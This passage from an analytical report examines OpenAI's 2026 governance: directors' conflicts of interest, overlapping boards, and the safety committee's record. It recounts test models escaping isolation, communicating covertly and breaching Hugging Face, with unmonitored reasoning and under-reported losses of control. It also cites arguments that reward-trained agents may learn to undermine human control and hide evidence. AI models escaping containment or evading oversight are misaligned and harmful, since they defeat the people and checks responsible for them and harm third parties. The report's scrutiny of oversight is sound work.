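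A stock-market listing would change this more than the memorandum does, because listed companies have to disclose significant dealings with their directors. In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed for a listing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, Chang (2026) expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of such dealings, especially Altman's.

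### Counting the directors' ties

Complaints about directors' outside interests began before the 2025 agreements. In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published "The OpenAI Files", a report that drew on more than 200 sources and, according to Fortune (2025), questioned OpenAI's leadership and its commitment to safety. The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists as one finding that directors with "significant potential conflicts of interest" were overseeing the restructuring.

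According to a summary of the report reposted on chachara.club, the more specific complaint was that OpenAI treated directors as independent if they owned no OpenAI equity, and so appeared to overlook investments in companies that profit from working with OpenAI. Under that definition, Ogunlesi's fund would not have counted against him. Another complaint in the summary was that no director had announced a recusal from the restructuring decision, although a director can step aside without announcing it. Paragraph 15 partly addresses the complaint about the definition because it covers any compromising interest, inside or outside OpenAI.

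By September 2026 the nonprofit had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain counted six with commercial ties to OpenAI "or its market". The table below combines its list with the Cerebras and Helion details from *OpenAI Report Card*.

| Director | Outside interest | Reported dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Investments in Helion Energy, Retro Biosciences, Cerebras and others | Cerebras has a $20 billion contract; Helion has been in talks to sell it power |
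| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which makes chatbots | Sierra builds on OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; shares in Cerebras | Quora is a major customer; Cerebras has the contract above |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of GIP, a partner in the $30 billion fund | None cited |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Customer |
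| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY, an American bank | Customer |

Ogunlesi is the only one of the six counted solely because of a stake in the market. If he were not counted, the total would be five of ten, which is still high but not a majority of the nonprofit's board.

Paragraph 15, however, applies to the company's board, which has nine members and therefore needs five independent directors. The board consists of the six people in the table plus Nakasone, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman. Even if Ogunlesi counts as independent, he and those three make only four, so to meet the requirement the company must also count at least one director whose own business deals with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on this point. It conceded that the company passes on a narrow reading of independence, with eight of nine directors, because Altman is the only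 employee or manager on the board.

Vélez and Vince are the best examples of why it is fair to ask whether a customer can be independent. They joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded Nubank, which has more than 135 million customers. Vince has run BNY since 2022 and was previously chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Taylor said in the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. NeoFeed reported that OpenAI wanted executives who had led large listed companies. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, called the appointments the clearest sign yet from OpenAI's boardroom that a listing was coming.

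Nubank and BNY are OpenAI's customers, unlike a landlord or chipmaker, which OpenAI pays. A customer wants low prices, reliable service and early access to new models, and has no obvious reason to want OpenAI to overspend on data centres. Early access could matter in a safety decision if delaying a release held up a bank's plans. But OpenAI's software is probably a small expense for a bank the size of BNY, and Vince has much more at stake in his job there. Sierra's position is different because its products depend on OpenAI's models, and Taylor chairs both companies' boards.

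The best defence of Ogunlesi and the two bankers is that relevant experience usually comes with business ties. Someone who knows how to finance a trillion dollars of construction has almost certainly financed some and probably still does. OpenAI could have looked for retired executives, as it had chosen a retired general in Nakasone, but they would have had less current knowledge and fewer useful contacts along with fewer current interests. This justifies having some directors with ties, but it is a less convincing reason for keeping the conflicts policy unpublished, because the rules for handling conflicts matter more when a board has more such directors.

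### Two boards with nearly the same members

Independence from OpenAI's business partners is separate from the nonprofit's independence from the company. The nonprofit controls the company mainly through its power to appoint and remove directors, but after Vélez and Vince joined, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the company's board. In September 2026 Christiano joined Kolter in serving only on the nonprofit's board, with a non-voting observer's seat on the company's, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards.

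If the nonprofit considered removing the company's directors for neglecting the mission, those nine would vote on their own removal. They would also be on both sides whenever the company needed the nonprofit's written consent, for example to change its governance guidelines. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this "a structural conflict of interest".

One advantage of the overlap is that people who owe a duty to the charity's mission take part directly in the company's decisions. Managers cannot easily keep them uninformed, as they might with a separate charity board that met a few times a year. But the overlap protects the mission only if directors keep it in mind when they act for a company with investors.

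Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He compared it to a corporate foundation. His claim about the past goes too far, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but Altman's reinstatement days later rather supports his point about control. Weissman was also speaking before Kolter testified about the safety committee's dealings with the company. OpenAI (2025) had argued in a May letter to the California attorney general that the nonprofit would control the company and be a large shareholder in it. Both are true on paper, but neither settles how the same people will behave in two roles.

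After examining the arrangement for months, the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted it and let the restructuring proceed, while acknowledging concerns about conflicts and board independence, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In a November 2025 comparison, even Not For Private Gain listed the majority-independent board among the commitments that had survived.

They agreed to a test of independence, but nothing published shows that they approved the board's finding on Ogunlesi or any other director. Vélez and Vince joined nine months later. The California attorney general says in paragraph 28 of the memorandum that he is relying solely on what OpenAI told him, and he reserves all his rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish which directors it considers independent and the standard it used.

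## What the safety committee did in 2026

On 12 May 2026 Kolter testified that the safety committee had held up models. The Associated Press had asked him about this six months earlier, and he had declined to answer. His testimony came in Musk v. Altman, the federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, challenged its move away from its charitable origins. Kolter said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that "many other times" its members had asked for information or more data before their final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain.

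Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its power over releases, but it leaves out almost everything needed to judge how well. He did not say which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. His account would fit a three-day delay for a missing test result or a three-month delay for a dangerous flaw, either before or after the October 2025 restructuring. The lack of pushback is much more encouraging if OpenAI had to give something up to meet the requests. It also suggests that the committee had never needed its power to require a delay.

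The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. Part-time directors can slow a launch just by saying they have not seen enough, without accusing anyone of recklessness. But they can only do this for models that someone brings to them for review.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He called the company "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". His answer about staff was fair enough, because the researchers work for the company. But the committee that can stop a release belongs to the nonprofit, and Not For Private Gain objected that Taylor's description ignored what OpenAI had promised the attorneys general. He may have been answering only the question he was asked, but his description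 is still odd coming from the chair of a charity whose most important remaining power concerns safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

The committee faced a much harder challenge in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests got out of the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. California later alleged that about 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected other customer-facing models or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

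The weeks before the attack reveal more about oversight than the attack itself. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had been communicating since 12 May, by coincidence the day Kolter testified. A team at OpenAI noticed that month but did not understand why it mattered. On 27 June the staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the cyber evaluations on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had not been running the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning on these evaluations.

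There is no public evidence that anyone told the committee about the warning signs before 21 July. OpenAI announced that day that the committee would oversee the investigation, the only role in the affair that OpenAI is known to have given it. The committee must therefore have known by then, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had known for a day or for two months.

If the staff thought the May and June signs were minor, they probably did not report them to senior managers, let alone to directors, and Kolter's right to the company board's information would not have helped him. The failure would then lie mainly in OpenAI's internal reporting, although the committee is supposed to oversee the company's safety processes, including reporting. If the members did know by early July and accepted the restart, their judgement was at fault. There was no release to halt on 7 July, but the committee's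 remit also covers model development, so it at least had grounds to ask questions.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation. No findings from the committee are public. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by 9 September, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view, according to the report Ammon News reprinted as *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

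Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued both the company and the nonprofit on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. It is unknown how many of the incidents the committee heard about.

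The suit rests on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on a breach of the 2025 agreements. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. That reply has some merit, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed or faced reports of models entering other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious, partly because OpenAI had noticed the problem early and failed to fix it. If the suit goes ahead, it may reveal what the directors knew, which OpenAI has not volunteered.

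### The pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI slowed its own work more than once after the incident. On 18 August it said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives as background the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's rules. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August.

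On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which no earlier OpenAI model had received. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra within days.

The committee has no documented role in the August pause, which Not For Private Gain describes as the company's decision. TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on releases "like Astra". If so, its members approved the model or at least chose not to stop it. There is no public record of when they met, what they saw or whether they set conditions.

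Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee "provides oversight of these decisions". That could mean reviewing every major decision beforehand or getting a summary afterwards. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the company had two boards. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026, the framework does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards. It also did not yet specify the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had intended to update it for that reason before any model reached that level, but Astra did so before the update.

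The committee bears some responsibility for this, because in 2024 OpenAI gave it the job of approving the safety framework. Its members either let OpenAI release Astra while the published rules for Critical models were still missing, or approved rules that the public has not seen. OpenAI did list specific protections for Astra, and in August it promised to revise the framework. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising these protections. A second framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, applies largely to models released outside the company, so it does little to cover the testing stage at which the Hugging Face incident began.

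A further pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after OpenAI's monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 28 September, during the pause, news came that OpenAI was withholding a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee has the power to hold back a finished model. Managers may have made this decision alone, or the committee's questions may have prompted it, much as Kolter had described in May. There is no public record of the committee requesting either the pause or the delay.

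OpenAI set out its new practice on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. This partly closes the gap that the July incident exposed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, had gone further and argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.

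It is less clear who conducts these reviews and whether the committee sees the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the November rules in some detail but does not mention the committee. It says that if an employee wants to disclose an incident and others disagree, the dispute goes to the Safety Advisory Group. An employee who thinks the public should know about an escape would therefore appeal to other people at the company. California's allegation about the undisclosed incidents is a good reason to let such disputes reach the directors as well.

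### Who works for the committee

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March, mostly to give away money and run its operations, and it had no chief executive. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the promise of resources in paragraph 13 of the memorandum. OpenAI is not known to have responded publicly to this finding. The committee may be borrowing company employees without saying so, which would ease its workload but wouldn't make it more independent.

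Paragraph 13 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the company to supply, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, including access to its models and advanced research. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee has no analysts of its own, the company's refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because the nonprofit's directors could insist. Most of them also sit on the company's board, however, so they would be imposing the expense on a company they oversee.

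The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends heavily on safety employees who are willing to speak up, and several left in 2026. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the technical contact for METR.

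Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council "because you hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said that they had followed the company's norms at the time. This is their side of a disputed dismissal. They also worried that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. If they are right, the committee no longer gets some of the warnings it otherwise would, whether or not the three dismissals were justified.

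They also told the committee that it was getting harder to monitor the most advanced models by reading their reasoning. Korbak had worked on the cause of such a decline in "Astra-class models". They urged OpenAI not to proceed with developments that would make monitoring harder still. That is a decision about which models to build, made long before a release review. The committee is not known to have replied publicly.

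Their first recommendation was that OpenAI keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access appeared much more restricted than Altman had promised. Even limited access could help the committee if the assessors' findings reach it directly, because it would then have a source of information other than management.

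### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the safety committee on 9 September 2026. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress would lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates, not the output of a model. He thought neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

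Christiano argued that AI may soon be able to do AI research by itself. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, and progress could accelerate sharply within months. He also argued that developers are training agents to obtain as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence. He thought recent incidents had made this second risk more than theoretical. He wanted developers to slow down where necessary and share evidence about risks, and he said the other committee members were taking the issues seriously.

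Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His own committee is very hard to judge by that standard. Two months after his appointment, California quoted his warning about the loss of control in its court complaint against the charity he helps govern as a director. The complaint attributed the warning only to "current and former employees of OpenAI".

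Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates advanced AI models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies to his government work, so he can take full part in the committee's decisions. It sensibly covers rivals' models too, because a director of one lab should not be evaluating another's. TechCrunch doubted that the recusal would quell wider concern about the industry's influence on policy, and it also prevents one of the government's best-known experts from working on evaluations.

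### The second nonprofit-only director

The 2025 agreements gave OpenAI until 28 October 2026 to have a second director who, like Kolter, sat on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board seven weeks before the deadline. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board, but that should not disqualify him, since Kolter is one too and the agreements count Kolter as a nonprofit-only director.

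The Delaware Department of Justice requires the nonprofit's board to have, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Kolter and Christiano meet this condition.

California's wording is less clear. Paragraph 14 says that at least one "current NFP director", in addition to the chair, will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means a director in October 2025, when the parties signed, then appointing Christiano did not satisfy the paragraph, and one of the people already on both boards had to give up the company seat. If it means a director in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies.

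The second reading is more plausible. The two attorneys general coordinated their reviews, so they probably would have said so if they had meant to impose different tests on the same board. Even Not For Private Gain, which reads the agreements strictly, paraphrased the condition without the word "current" and urged OpenAI to "name" a second director, which suggests that a newcomer would qualify. One argument for the stricter reading is that it would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards, whereas adding Christiano left all nine in place. Neither attorney general is known to have said publicly whether Christiano meets the condition.

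### The annual report and the board in December 2026

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the company to publish a report at least once a year showing progress towards its mission. The first was due around the end of October 2026. The company had not published one when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September. It is unclear whether one has appeared since, so there is no known annual report that describes the safety committee's work.

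A report could also meet the requirement without saying anything about the committee. The memorandum asks only for progress towards the mission, and it makes the company the author, so the body under supervision would be describing its supervision. Not For Private Gain asked for much more:

- the committee's part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, and how OpenAI kept it informed;
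- the dates and reasons for the delays it had required or requested;
- the meaning of "safety and security" in the contract that gives it an approval right;
- specific figures for its staff and budget;
- whether it reviewed the Pentagon contract;
- whether its rights would survive a stock-market listing.

OpenAI could answer most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker. It could disclose how many people work for the committee, for example, though some details of the delays might be sensitive.

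Nakasone, Kolter and Ogunlesi were still directors in September 2026, and no later departure is known. If the members named in 2024 have all stayed, the safety committee now consists of Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman.
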